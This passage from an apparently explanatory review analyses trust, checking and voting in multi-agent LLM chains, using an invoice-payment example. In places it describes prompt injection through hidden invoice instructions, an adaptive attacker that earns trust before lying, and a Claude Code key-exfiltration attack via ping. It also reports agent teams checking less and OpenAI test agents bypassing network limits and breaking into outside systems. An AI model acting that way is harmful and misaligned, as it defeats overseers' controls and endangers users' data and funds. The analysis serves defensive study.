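The gap between 98.6% and 81.2% is good evidence that retries aren't independent, but it is not good evidence for contamination. Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2%, so the formula was bound to reproduce that figure. Differences in difficulty would explain the same data. If the agent could solve 81.2% of the problems, each with a 94% chance per attempt, and had no chance on the rest, it would also solve about 76% at first and 81% within three attempts. Yang found similar gaps for two agents that started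 each attempt afresh, where contamination can't be the cause, and attributes those to difficulty. (Some of the paper's later proofs contain sign errors, but they don't affect this formula.)

The remedy depends on why the matcher fails. If its earlier attempt misleads it, the company should clear the context before each retry, as Yang recommends. If the supplier's order numbers are ambiguous, a retry with cleared context will fail in the same way, and the company needs a different model or a clerk.

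Suppose that, for either reason, the matcher gets only 40% of rejected invoices right on its second attempt. With one retry, it succeeds on 966 invoices in 1,000 instead of 988. But only about 15 wrong matches get past the check, compared with 50 without it, and the other 19 invoices go to a clerk. The check is still worthwhile when retries are poor, because much of its value comes from stopping errors before they turn into payments.

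### Voting

Instead of checking one matcher, the company could run three and take the majority answer. The vote succeeds when at least two of the three are right:

vote success = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote among three matchers, each rated 0.95, reaches about 0.993 if they fail independently. Some of the remaining failures are harmless, because when two matchers make different mistakes, no answer has a majority and the company can pass the invoice to a clerk.

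The vote doesn't help against a common-cause failure. Engineers often allow for this by splitting each agent's failures into a shared part and an independent part. If a fifth of the matcher's failures have a common cause, all three copies fail together on 10 invoices in 1,000. On the other 990, each copy fails about 4% of the time, so two or more fail on roughly 5 invoices. The vote then fails on about 15 invoices in 1,000, double the 7 it would fail on if all failures were independent, and its probability of success is about 0.985. Adding more matchers would reduce only the 5 failures without a common cause, so the probability can't exceed 0.99.

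Voting also can't repair errors made earlier in the chain. If the reader misreads $1,450 as $14,500, all three matchers look for an order of $14,500. Voting on the matcher raises the chain to 0.934 with independent failures and to 0.927 with the common cause. The check with *v* = 0.8 and independent retries gave 0.931 and needed about 1.04 matcher runs per invoice instead of three, plus the check itself.

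The agents in a vote are rarely equally good, and weaker agents can outvote the best one. Three matchers rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 reach only 0.988 by majority vote, so the company would do better to use the first one alone.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* shows this in a real system that extracts official hazard statements from chemical safety pages. Three models each processed nine substances ten times, and the system kept each statement that at least two models reported. The table gives the range of estimated failure probabilities when four-fifths of the substances have more than one hazard statement.

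| Configuration | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models' results | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 0.012 to 0.050 |
| Vote, calculated with a voting program that fails 5% of the time | 0.083 to 0.108 |

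The vote protected the system from its weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. It corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. In the remaining case, a server error left only two models in the vote, and one of them missed a hazard. The researchers recommend comparing a vote with the best single agent rather than the average one, and testing the program that combines the answers like any other component. If that program failed 5% of the time, it would cancel most of the vote's advantage over even the middle model. In the company's case, a voting program that failed once in 100 invoices would lower the figure for the three matchers from 0.993 to 0.983.

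The ranges show how the estimates vary with the statistical starting assumptions, and they are probably too narrow, because ten runs on the same substance are not independent. When the researchers counted each substance only once, the range for the best model widened to 0.004–0.335, and the calculated range for the vote widened to 0.048–0.407. So the study can't establish whether the vote was really worse than GPT-5-mini. It also provides little evidence about shared causes of failure, since hardly any failures coincided and nine substances are too few to tell why.

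### Agents that check less in teams

In the formulas, *v* is a fixed property of a check, but an agent may check less carefully when it works with others. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI teams with single models on 12 tasks. The teams behaved less ethically, although each member had received the same kind of ethical training as the single models.

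A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Results improved when one agent was named safety lead, or when a coordinator published a safety specification for the team.

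These studies concern safety and ethics, so the effect on a check for wrong purchase orders may be smaller, but it wouldn't have to be large to matter. Two independent checks with a *v* of 0.8 would together catch 96% of the matcher's errors and raise the matcher to 0.998. If each checking agent relied on the other and its *v* fell to 0.5, the two would catch only 75% and raise the matcher to 0.987, slightly less than the 0.990 it gets from one careful check.

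The company should therefore make one agent responsible for each check and measure *v* with the whole chain running. It could plant 50 wrong matches among real invoices, with the bank connection switched off, and count how many the check stops. If the check stops 40, the estimate of *v* is 0.8, with a Wilson lower bound of 0.67. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the planted matches should resemble mistakes the matcher has made.

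## What happens when agents are given trust values?

A company can also tell its agents how far to trust one another. If the checker knows that the matcher makes more errors than the reader, it could check the matcher's work more carefully. That helps only if language models respond sensibly to what they learn about other agents. Three relevant experiments put trust into the prompt, attached numerical weights to agents' messages, or let agents judge a partner from experience.

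### Trust written into the prompt

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent that trusts its partner more also gives away more information. A "keeper" agent holds confidential information, and a "seeker" agent asks it for something. In one scenario, the keeper manages a gold company whose warehouse is on fire, and the seeker is an employee who asks for the door code to help move the gold. The 19 scenarios were set in companies, a deep-sea submersible and a colony on Mars. The researchers set the keeper's trust in the seeker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations between keeper and seeker, which the paper calls "chains".

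They expected a careful keeper to share only the minimum that the task requires. A project manager who is planning a budget needs the total payroll, for example, but not each person's salary. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the keeper's final output goes beyond that minimum. Authorization drift is the variance of this rate across the three trust levels:

drift = average of (rate at each level − mean rate)²

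The table gives the results for AgentScope, the main software framework in the study.

| Model and defence | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Mean rate | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.024 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek, secret split up | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.017 |
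| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3 8B, secret split up | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3 8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.013 |

Without a defence, every model exposed more as trust rose. DeepSeek did the same in two other frameworks, but its exposure rate at the lowest trust level was much higher there (0.26 in LangGraph and 0.38 in AutoGen). Xu and colleagues rank LangGraph as the framework most sensitive to trust, with a drift of 0.030. That seems to be a mistake, because the rates they give for it (0.261, 0.462 and 0.468) produce a drift of only about 0.009.

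One defence divided the secret among several keepers, so that a seeker needed pieces from more than one. The other added a guardian agent with a long anti-fraud code of conduct. The researchers emphasise that the defences cut drift by 38% to 88%, but the mean exposure rate fell by only 13% to 30%. Drift measures how much the rate varies, so it also falls when exposure gets worse at low trust. For example, when the secret was split up, Llama's exposure rate at the lowest trust level tripled from 0.05 to 0.15. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to extra messages between keepers, which they count as slight exposure. The guardian was slightly better at reducing leaks on both models.

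Another problem is that the strict form of the measure, which the researchers appear to have used, counts any sensitive information as over-exposure, even when the task can't succeed without it. A manager who shares the door code during a fire may be making a sensible decision. Xu and colleagues also report that trust made agents more successful at their tasks, but the success rates they give for Llama are identical to its over-exposure rates. So the study shows that trust increases over-exposure, but gives no separate evidence that it improves task success. The results cover six pairings of model and framework, which leaves at most four or five conversations on average for each scenario and trust level.

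The study also probably didn't test graded trust. The published prompts contain no trust values, only statements such as "You don't trust Jay at all" or "you trust Jay very much", with no wording for 0.5. Many also give a reason. In one Mars scenario, the low-trust prompt mentions that Jay has abused medical supplies before, while the high-trust prompt describes Jay as very responsible. The keeper is therefore responding to a description of a colleague, and it shares more when the description is good. The researchers also mention a gate that becomes less strict as trust rises, but they don't specify how it works. If the gate was active, it would have built part of the effect into the experiment.

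### Do models use a stated number correctly?

Other researchers have put actual numbers into prompts, and probability theory gives a standard for judging the response. Take a question with four possible answers and a source that is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. When the source recommends an answer, the odds on that answer should be multiplied by:

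3r / (1 − r)

At *r* = 0.9 the odds rise by a factor of 27, and at 0.5 by a factor of 3. At 0.25 the source is only guessing, so the odds should stay the same. Below that, a recommendation is evidence against the answer.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, did not follow this pattern. Both moved substantially towards the recommended answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or 0%. They also followed recommendations from the user's dog about as readily as those from a friend. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted source weakened its influence but didn't remove it. The models moved away from an answer when the prompt stated that it was wrong. So telling a model that an answer is wrong may work better than giving the source a low trust value, at least for small models.

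The number still has some effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow the same claim from the same source more often when the source's stated accuracy is higher. The effect varies by model. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt gave the source's reliability as 20%, 8.8% at 50% and 58.6% at 90%. Claude did so 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the number. A company that writes "0.95" into four agents' prompts could therefore get four different levels of trust if the agents run on different models.

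Other features of the text can also outweigh a source's real quality. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models criticised impossible statistics presented on their own. When one of four sources contained the same made-up statistics, the models chose that source as the most credible 76% to 100% of the time.

### Trust weights in a group discussion

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied agents that discuss a question over several rounds. They describe the process with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how people in a group change their opinions. An agent's belief is a probability for each possible answer, and in each round it changes as follows:

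new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × α × current belief + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs

Here γ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and α is its resistance to changing its current one. Both lie between 0 and 1. The weights in the average are the agent's trust in each neighbour, and they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the checker is 80% sure that an invoice is forged, with γ at 0.2 and α at 0.5. The matcher is 90% sure, but an attacker has hijacked the reader, which puts the chance of forgery at 0%. If the checker gives both colleagues equal weight, its belief in a forgery drops to 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.66. If it gives the reader a weight of only 0.1, its belief stays at about 0.80.

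In the model, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts every agent connected to it if the others have no attachment to their initial beliefs (γ = 0). Giving the stubborn agent a low trust weight only delays this. If the others share the same initial belief and α is 0.5, they retain 60% of that belief after ten rounds when the stubborn agent's weight is 0.1, compared with 6% when its weight is 0.5.

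When the other agents have some attachment to their initial beliefs, the group settles on a mixture of those beliefs and the attacker's opinion, and the attacker's share depends on its position. For a team of six with γ at 0.2, α at 0.5 and equal weights, the formulas give an attacker 72% of the final average opinion if it is the hub through which all the others communicate, 40% if everyone talks to everyone, and 29% if it is one of the agents around the hub. When everyone talks to everyone, cutting the attacker's trust weight from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces its share from 40% to 24%. When the attacker is the hub, trust weights make no difference in the model, because the other agents communicate only with it.

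Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, using 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. They gave one agent in each team a random wrong answer and told it to defend that answer for ten rounds. The attack success rate is the share of the other agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that such agents get right without an attacker. In teams of six, this rate averaged 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% with all agents connected to each other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge.

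In one case, a user wanted to send a text message. All five honest agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash, chose a tool called SMS_v2. The attacker insisted that this name was a trap and that the right tool was petFood. The hub agreed with the attacker after one round, and the other four agents did after two.

The Friedkin–Johnsen formula fitted the agents' stated beliefs well, explaining 85% to 98% of the variation on average, depending on the model and question set. It also predicted the last three rounds fairly well from the earlier ones. But the prompts specified how far agents should move, which weakens these results as evidence of how models naturally behave. Agents with medium agreeableness, for instance, had instructions to shift by 30% to 40% when a colleague exposed a real flaw in their reasoning.

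To test trust weights, the researchers had the system's owner score each agent on questions with known answers. The owner attached the score to the agent's messages, for example "TRUST_WEIGHT=0.650", and the other agents had instructions in their prompt to follow the colleagues with the highest scores. Under the warm-up method, the score was the square of an agent's accuracy on ten initial questions and never changed, so an agent with 80% accuracy got 0.64. Under the sparse method, every agent started at 0.5 and the owner updated the scores on a random 20% of the questions. A combined method set the scores with the warm-up and then updated them as in the sparse method. An adaptive attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and began lying afterwards.

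| Attacker | Trust weights | Ministral 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% | 22% |
| Always wrong | Sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Always wrong | Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Adaptive | Warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% | 73% |
| Adaptive | Combined | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% | 22% |

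Trust weights from the warm-up cut the mean attack success rate by more than two thirds when the attacker was always wrong. The sparse method helped less and made MiniMax's results slightly worse. Fixed weights were far worse than no weights against the adaptive attacker, because the other agents had been told to follow it. It had earned trust by being honest first, as the dishonest payer did with 1,000 honest payments.

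Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates restore the defence, but their results only partly support this. With the combined method, the adaptive attacker succeeded 22% of the time on average, the same rate as for an attacker without trust weights. Two models did better than they did without weights, and three did worse. One reason is that the updates are slow. Under the researchers' formula, an attacker's weight falls from 1 to below 0.5 only after the owner has caught four wrong answers. If the owner checks one question in five, that takes about 20 questions.

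### Trust that agents form for themselves

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much agents would pay to check a partner when they were given no trust values. Four agents play a series of games in which they try to escape a room using a four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to check a puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins as their score, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

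The model under test controls three agents, and a script controls the fourth, D, so that Chen can decide when D is wrong. Chen measures trust by how much less the three agents check when they remember earlier games than when they don't. The table gives the total checks per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
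| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Trust formed quickly in the four more capable models, which cut their checks by about 60% to 85% when D was reliable. GPT-5.4-mini made a smaller cut, and Chen gives conflicting accounts of whether it was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) also found a gap between larger and smaller models. On hard science questions, leading models used past answers to identify the most reliable of four colleagues more than 85% of the time. Two small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

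The drop in checks reflects more than trust in D. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only about 7% of its checks at D, or 0.2 per game, so most of its reduction of 2.4 checks must have come from checking the other agents less. Those agents were copies of GPT-5.1. A company whose agents share a model should be wary of them checking each other less, since copies may make the same mistakes.

A failure reduced trust, but models reacted differently. When D was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game in the games D got right, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87 compared with 2.20. A single failure in the first game eliminated Gemini 3.1 Pro's reduction in checks but had no visible effect on Sonnet's total number of checks. GPT-5.1 responded to that failure by directing 48% of its checks at D, while the two Claude models kept spreading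 their checks over the whole team.

Trust took longer to recover than to form, and recovery depended on when the failures happened. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% after D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. A Beta estimate would be the same in both cases, since 9 successes and 2 failures give 0.77 in any order. A rule that discounts old evidence would give D a lower trust value when the second failure came later, but both models checked D less in that case, as if they trusted it more.

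GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in all six scenarios, from 3.80 per agent when D was always right to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that never formed trust, earned the fewest in all six, from 0.69 to 1.17. In the scenarios with failures, its agents survived 44% of the time, and 99% of their deaths happened in rounds when nobody volunteered.

This result shows that constant checking can be harmful, but it depends heavily on the game's rules. The game punishes delay with random elimination, and D was right in at least 8 of every 11 games, so volunteering early was usually a good choice. Delay can be safer than error in other settings. For example, an unpaid invoice is less dangerous than a wrong payment of $400,000. The ranking also doesn't show that learning to trust improves scores. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust but scored 3.44 when D was reliable, ahead of both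 Claude models, probably because it checked so little from the start. Chen acknowledges that the scores apply only to this game. The samples are small, with five series of games for each model when D was reliable and ten for each pattern of failures.

### Values that a model reads and values that code enforces

| Experiment | What raises or lowers trust | Who acts on it | Longest path tested |
|---|---|---|---|
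| Xu and colleagues | The wording of the prompt | The keeper's model | Keeper to seeker |
| Abedini and colleagues | Correct answers on questions the owner checks | The models that read the weights | Edge agent to hub to edge agent |
| Chen | The model's memory of earlier games | The model that decides whether to check | One agent to a teammate |

In all three experiments, a language model decided how to act on the trust it had. Even where the system's owner calculated the weights, the agents received them as text in a prompt. Such text may influence the model's answer, but a persuasive message can outweigh it. If ordinary code instead blocks any payment with a trust value below 0.9, persuading the payer isn't enough to get the money sent.

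After the warm-up, the always-wrong attacker had a weight of zero, yet 21% of Ministral's honest agents still ended with a wrong answer. The attacker did not cause all of these errors, since about 13% of Ministral's agents also went from right to wrong with no attacker present. But a program that deleted messages from any agent with a weight of zero would have removed the attacker's influence entirely. Jlassi and colleagues keep trust values outside the model in this way. Nipu and colleagues address the Trust Paradox with code that withdraws an agent's permissions when its trust value falls, though they tested it only in a numerical simulation without language models.

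Code can't correct a wrong trust value. The adaptive attacker earned a weight of 1, so a program that enforced the weights would also have passed on the attacker's lies. Where a model has to judge, for example, whether an unusual explanation from the matcher is plausible, the matcher's trust value can only inform that judgement.

### What this means for long chains

None of the experiments followed a trust value along a chain like the one that handles invoices. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula can be applied to such a chain, although nobody has tested the result. If each agent listens only to the one before it, a stubborn attacker's share of the next agent's final belief is:

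ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

With γ at 0.2 and α at 0.5, ψ is about 0.67. A hijacked reader's share of the next agent's belief is multiplied by ψ at each step, so it would be 67% for the matcher, 44% for the checker and 30% for the payer. If γ is zero, ψ is 1 and the reader's share of the payer's belief would be 100%, however long the chain is.

For an invoice amount, γ is probably close to zero, because the later agents have no belief of their own about what the supplier charged. Relative trust weights can't help either, since an agent with only one source gives that source a weight of 1. The company would do better to give the checker the original invoice, so that it can form its own belief about the amount before it sees what the reader and the matcher have written.

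## Which rule suits which decision?

A company can use trust values to decide whether a payment may go ahead and whether a person should check it first. Permission mostly depends on where the information came from, which a ranking can express. Deciding what to check requires an estimate of how often payments go wrong, so the trust value must be a probability.

### When to pay without a review

Suppose a review costs *c* and catches every error, a wrong payment costs *L*, and a payment is right with probability *p*. Paying without a review loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it is cheaper than a review when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *c*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

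pay without a review if *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

Chow published an older version of this rule in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if *p* is well calibrated.

| Cost of review | Loss from a wrong payment | Threshold | Decision at 0.95 (lowest value) | Decision at 0.894 (product) |
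|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $30 | 0.867 | Pay | Pay |
| $4 | $50 | 0.92 | Pay | Review |
| $5 | $500 | 0.99 | Review | Review |

In the middle row, the choice of rule changes the decision. If the agents fail independently, paying without a review loses $5.30 per invoice on average, so the company should spend $4 on the review. If their failures overlap as much as possible, the average loss is only $2.50, and the review costs more than it saves. The company would have to measure the overlap to know which figure is closer. But at a review cost of $4, the two rules lead to different decisions only when a failure would lose between about $38 and $80. Outside that range, the company can choose correctly without knowing how the failures overlap.

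The probability must also refer to the error that causes the loss. Suppose 80 of the chain's 106 failures per 1,000 invoices are stops that the agents themselves report. Those invoices go to a clerk anyway. Of the 920 payments that go out, 26 are wrong, so the average loss is $1.41 per payment at *L* = $50. The company should then pay without a review, even though the chain's overall success rate is below the threshold.

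Reviewers also make mistakes, which lowers the threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can hand its task to a larger one, and derives the threshold *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the chance that the larger model gets the task right. If the company's reviewer gets 97% of invoices right, the threshold in the middle row falls from 0.92 to 0.89, and the product, 0.894, is now just high enough to pay the invoice.

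These formulas treat each invoice separately, but an unreviewed error can enter shared records and mislead the agents later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) allows for this with a cost per action of *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*), where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* is the expected harm from one of them, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If *h* is half of *c*, the simple rule leaves every action unreviewed, but with *β* = 1, reviewing half of the actions minimizes the cost.

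Reviewers' time is limited, so the company should also consider which invoices to give them. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which actions to check, using simulated agents that each took 20 actions per task. With the same amount of computing and the same kinds of check, 14.75% of tasks had a seriously harmful error when the system prioritised actions by their chance of failure alone. Prioritising by the chance of failure times the consequences cut this to 5.82%. The researchers' own method, which also considers the resources each kind of check uses, had a rate of 7.02% and sent 8.7% of actions to a person instead of 12.6%. The researchers assumed how well each check works, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact rates.

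### When the estimate is uncertain

Suppose the company improves the chain until 95% of its test payments are right, and the threshold is still 0.92.

| Test result | Beta estimate | Decision | Wilson lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 right | 0.909 | Review | 0.764 | Review |
| 95 of 100 right | 0.941 | Pay | 0.888 | Review |
| 950 of 1,000 right | 0.949 | Pay | 0.935 | Pay |

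After 100 tests, the two estimates lead to different decisions. The Beta estimate is right for keeping the average cost of the next payment low, because the expected loss depends only on the average of the plausible success rates. The lower bound protects the company against a chain that is much worse than it looks. It also leads to more early reviews, which reveal errors that might otherwise go unnoticed.

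A formal guarantee requires a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues add a safety margin to the measured risk and allow direct execution only if the total is below a chosen limit. With 40,000 records, the margin was about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible loss. The rule couldn't certify any limit below 0.014, although the true risk was under 0.005.

A biased estimate is harder to correct than a noisy one, because more records of the same kind don't remove the bias. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that overestimating every probability by a given amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. If the company overrates its chain by 0.04, it effectively uses a threshold of 0.88 and pays invoices that it should review.

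They also tested whether language models apply a sensible threshold themselves. Eight models made predictions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, then chose whether to act or hand the decision to a person. The estimated accuracy at which a model acted half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would usually hand over even a prediction that was certain to be right. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the cases compared. When an error cost four times as much as a review, a prompt that stated this ratio and allowed more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. But ordinary code can compare a probability with a threshold correctly every time, so the company has little reason to leave the comparison to an agent.

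### One combined score

Two invoices show how the possible designs differ. One comes by email from an unknown address, with hidden instructions for the agents to pay into a new account. The other comes from a genuine supplier through the company's portal, but the reader confidently misreads $1,450 as $14,500.

Some systems combine everything they know about an agent into one score. Microsoft (2026) offers a toolkit that scores agents from 0 to 1,000 and sorts them into five tiers. In one of its examples, an agent accepts another only if it scores at least 700. Shi and colleagues combine more kinds of evidence. They calculate trust in the agent's picture of the world by multiplying the source's reliability by the model's certainty and by its consistency over repeated attempts. They also divide by a damage figure, which is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data are, how hard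 the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread.

Suppose the company rates the email source 0.2 and the portal 1, the reader is 98% certain of both invoices, and the damage is 0.4. With the other factors at 1 and the earlier thresholds of 2 and 1, the injected invoice scores 0.49, so the system blocks it. The misread invoice scores 2.45, so the system pays $14,500.

A combined score is useful because it lets several mild doubts add up. Three factors of 0.7 multiply to 0.34, whereas the weakest-link rule would still give 0.7. But the combined score hides the reason for the doubt. A blurred scan from the portal, with a certainty of 0.2, would score 0.5, almost the same as the injected invoice. The company should ask for a better copy of the scan, but a better copy of the injected invoice would be just as dangerous.

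### Two separate values

The company could instead use an integrity label to decide what an invoice may authorize, and a probability to decide how much to check. The weakest-link rule would determine the label, and the reliability calculation would produce the probability.

The injected invoice is labeled "untrusted". If only trusted data may set the account number, the bank tool refuses the new account, however reliable the four agents are. A genuine emailed invoice could still go ahead after endorsement. The misread invoice is labeled "trusted", so the company compares the chain's 0.894 with the threshold of 0.92. Because 0.894 is below the threshold, the company sends the invoice to a reviewer, who sees $1,450 on the original.

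However, the review catches this error only because it covers every invoice from the chain. If the company used the reader's confidence to select invoices for review, this one would not be selected. The company should also avoid basing *L* on the amount the reader extracted, because if that amount is too low, the error will look less costly than it is.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, give a reason for the separation: evidence can be relevant to a decision without having the authority to determine it. An invoice is good evidence of what a supplier wants, but it shouldn't be able to change the supplier's bank details. When they changed only the authority of a statement's source in 450 controlled tasks, the models' actions differed in just 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence, and in 1.7% where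 it supported that evidence. The models' weak response to authority is another reason to let code enforce the labels.

*Kairos* divides decisions in a similar way. A written policy decides most actions from the sources of the data, and a language model or a person decides the rest. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, while agents completed about as many harmless tasks as without a defence. When the system refused every action the policy couldn't approve, attacks succeeded about as often as with the second step, but agents completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The second step is therefore valuable, though in this test it relied on a model's judgement and not a measured probability.

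### No trust in the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The system should then stay secure whichever model the company uses and however badly that model behaves. Its security would depend on a small trusted computing base, which includes the written policy and a monitor that checks every action against that policy.

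The researchers analyse 11 real attacks, including one on the coding agent Claude Code. The attacker hid an instruction in a file for the agent to read secret keys and send them out with the "ping" command. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for ping. Changing the model's trust value wouldn't have closed that gap.

Critics object that a capable agent will eventually find a way around its restrictions. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents with some safeguards switched off used a shared software service to bypass network limits. They broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The researchers reply that the restrictions were incomplete, because the shared service could make outside requests for the agents. That is a fair explanation, but finding every such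 route in a large system is hard. The invoice chain should be easier to secure, since only one tool sends money.

A policy that takes account numbers only from the supplier records blocks the injected invoice, but it doesn't block the misread amount if $14,500 is within the payment limit. The researchers say they don't try to eliminate hallucinations and that bad data can still do harm through the values an agent passes to a tool. The company could require every amount to equal the amount on a purchase order, but the matcher might then pick an order for $14,500.

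| Design | Injected invoice | Misread amount |
|---|---|---|
| One combined score | Blocked for its low score | Paid, because the reader is confident |
| Two separate values | Blocked by the label | Reviewed, because the chain is below the threshold |
| No trust in the model | Blocked by the policy | Paid if the amount is within the limit |

The two-value design is compatible with the design that places no trust in the model, as long as a high probability can never relax a permission. The company could use the policy to set what the payer may do, and use the chain's success rate only to choose which permitted payments to review. This combination seems best for the invoice chain. A single combined score is better suited to choosing between agents that would have the same permissions anyway.

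### A hybrid with five layers of trust

The Trust-Gated Capability Control system of Nipu and colleagues keeps several trust values and combines them, but allows one bad value to override the others. Each agent has a value for its reliability about facts, its behaviour, its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. The values resemble Beta estimates, except that old evidence fades and each failure counts several times. If an agent passes a share *ρ* of the checks on a layer and each failure counts *ω* times, its value settles at:

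*ρ* / (*ρ* + *ω*(1 − *ρ*))

With *ω* = 3, an agent that passes 95% of its checks gets a grade of 0.864. The grade is deliberately cautious, so the company shouldn't compare it with 1 − *c*/*L*.

Weaknesses in earlier layers then reduce this value:

effective trust in a layer = its own trust × product of [1 − *C*(1 − trust in the earlier layer)]

The product covers all the earlier layers, and *C* measures how strongly the layer depends on each. Suppose an agent behaves cooperatively, with a behaviour value of 0.82, but its reliability value has fallen to 0.125. If behaviour depends fully on reliability (*C* = 1), its effective trust is only 0.10.

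The composite is a weighted average of the effective values *T*, with weights *α* that add up to 1:

composite = (sum of *α* × *T*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* is negative, which pulls the average towards the lowest value. The weights shift towards the layers that have recently caused the most harm. An agent gets a permission, such as sending money, only if the composite reaches that permission's threshold and each required layer reaches its own threshold. The system repeats the test at every step and withdraws the permission if the agent fails.

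Nipu and colleagues prove that the composite can't exceed the lowest effective value multiplied by (smallest weight)^(1/*p*). With equal weights and *p* = −6, this factor is 1.31, so a reliability value of 0.125 caps the composite at 0.16, however good the agent's behaviour is. This cap doesn't require the formula for effective trust. That formula never raises a value, so a low value in any layer caps the composite even if no layer depends on another.

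The guarantee for the adaptive weights is less convincing. It relies on a result for weights based on cumulative losses, but this formula uses a recent average. With the learning rate from the proof and 1,000 steps, the largest weight could exceed the smallest by at most 12%, so the weights would hardly adapt.

The researchers simulated an agent whose reliability on facts fell from about 90% to 30% while its behaviour stayed good. The limits on the composite held in all 20,000 random cases, as the proof requires. The settled values matched the formula to within 0.007 on average. The system withdrew the risky permission after 3.1 steps on average, whereas testing behaviour alone would never have led it to do so.

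That speed probably depends on a narrow safety margin. At the settings used, three failed checks in a row would lower the reliability value only from 0.75 to about 0.64. The composite must already have been close to its threshold of 0.55, so an honest agent could also lose its permission through bad luck. The results don't show how often this happened. The simulation also assumed that an informative check exists for every layer.

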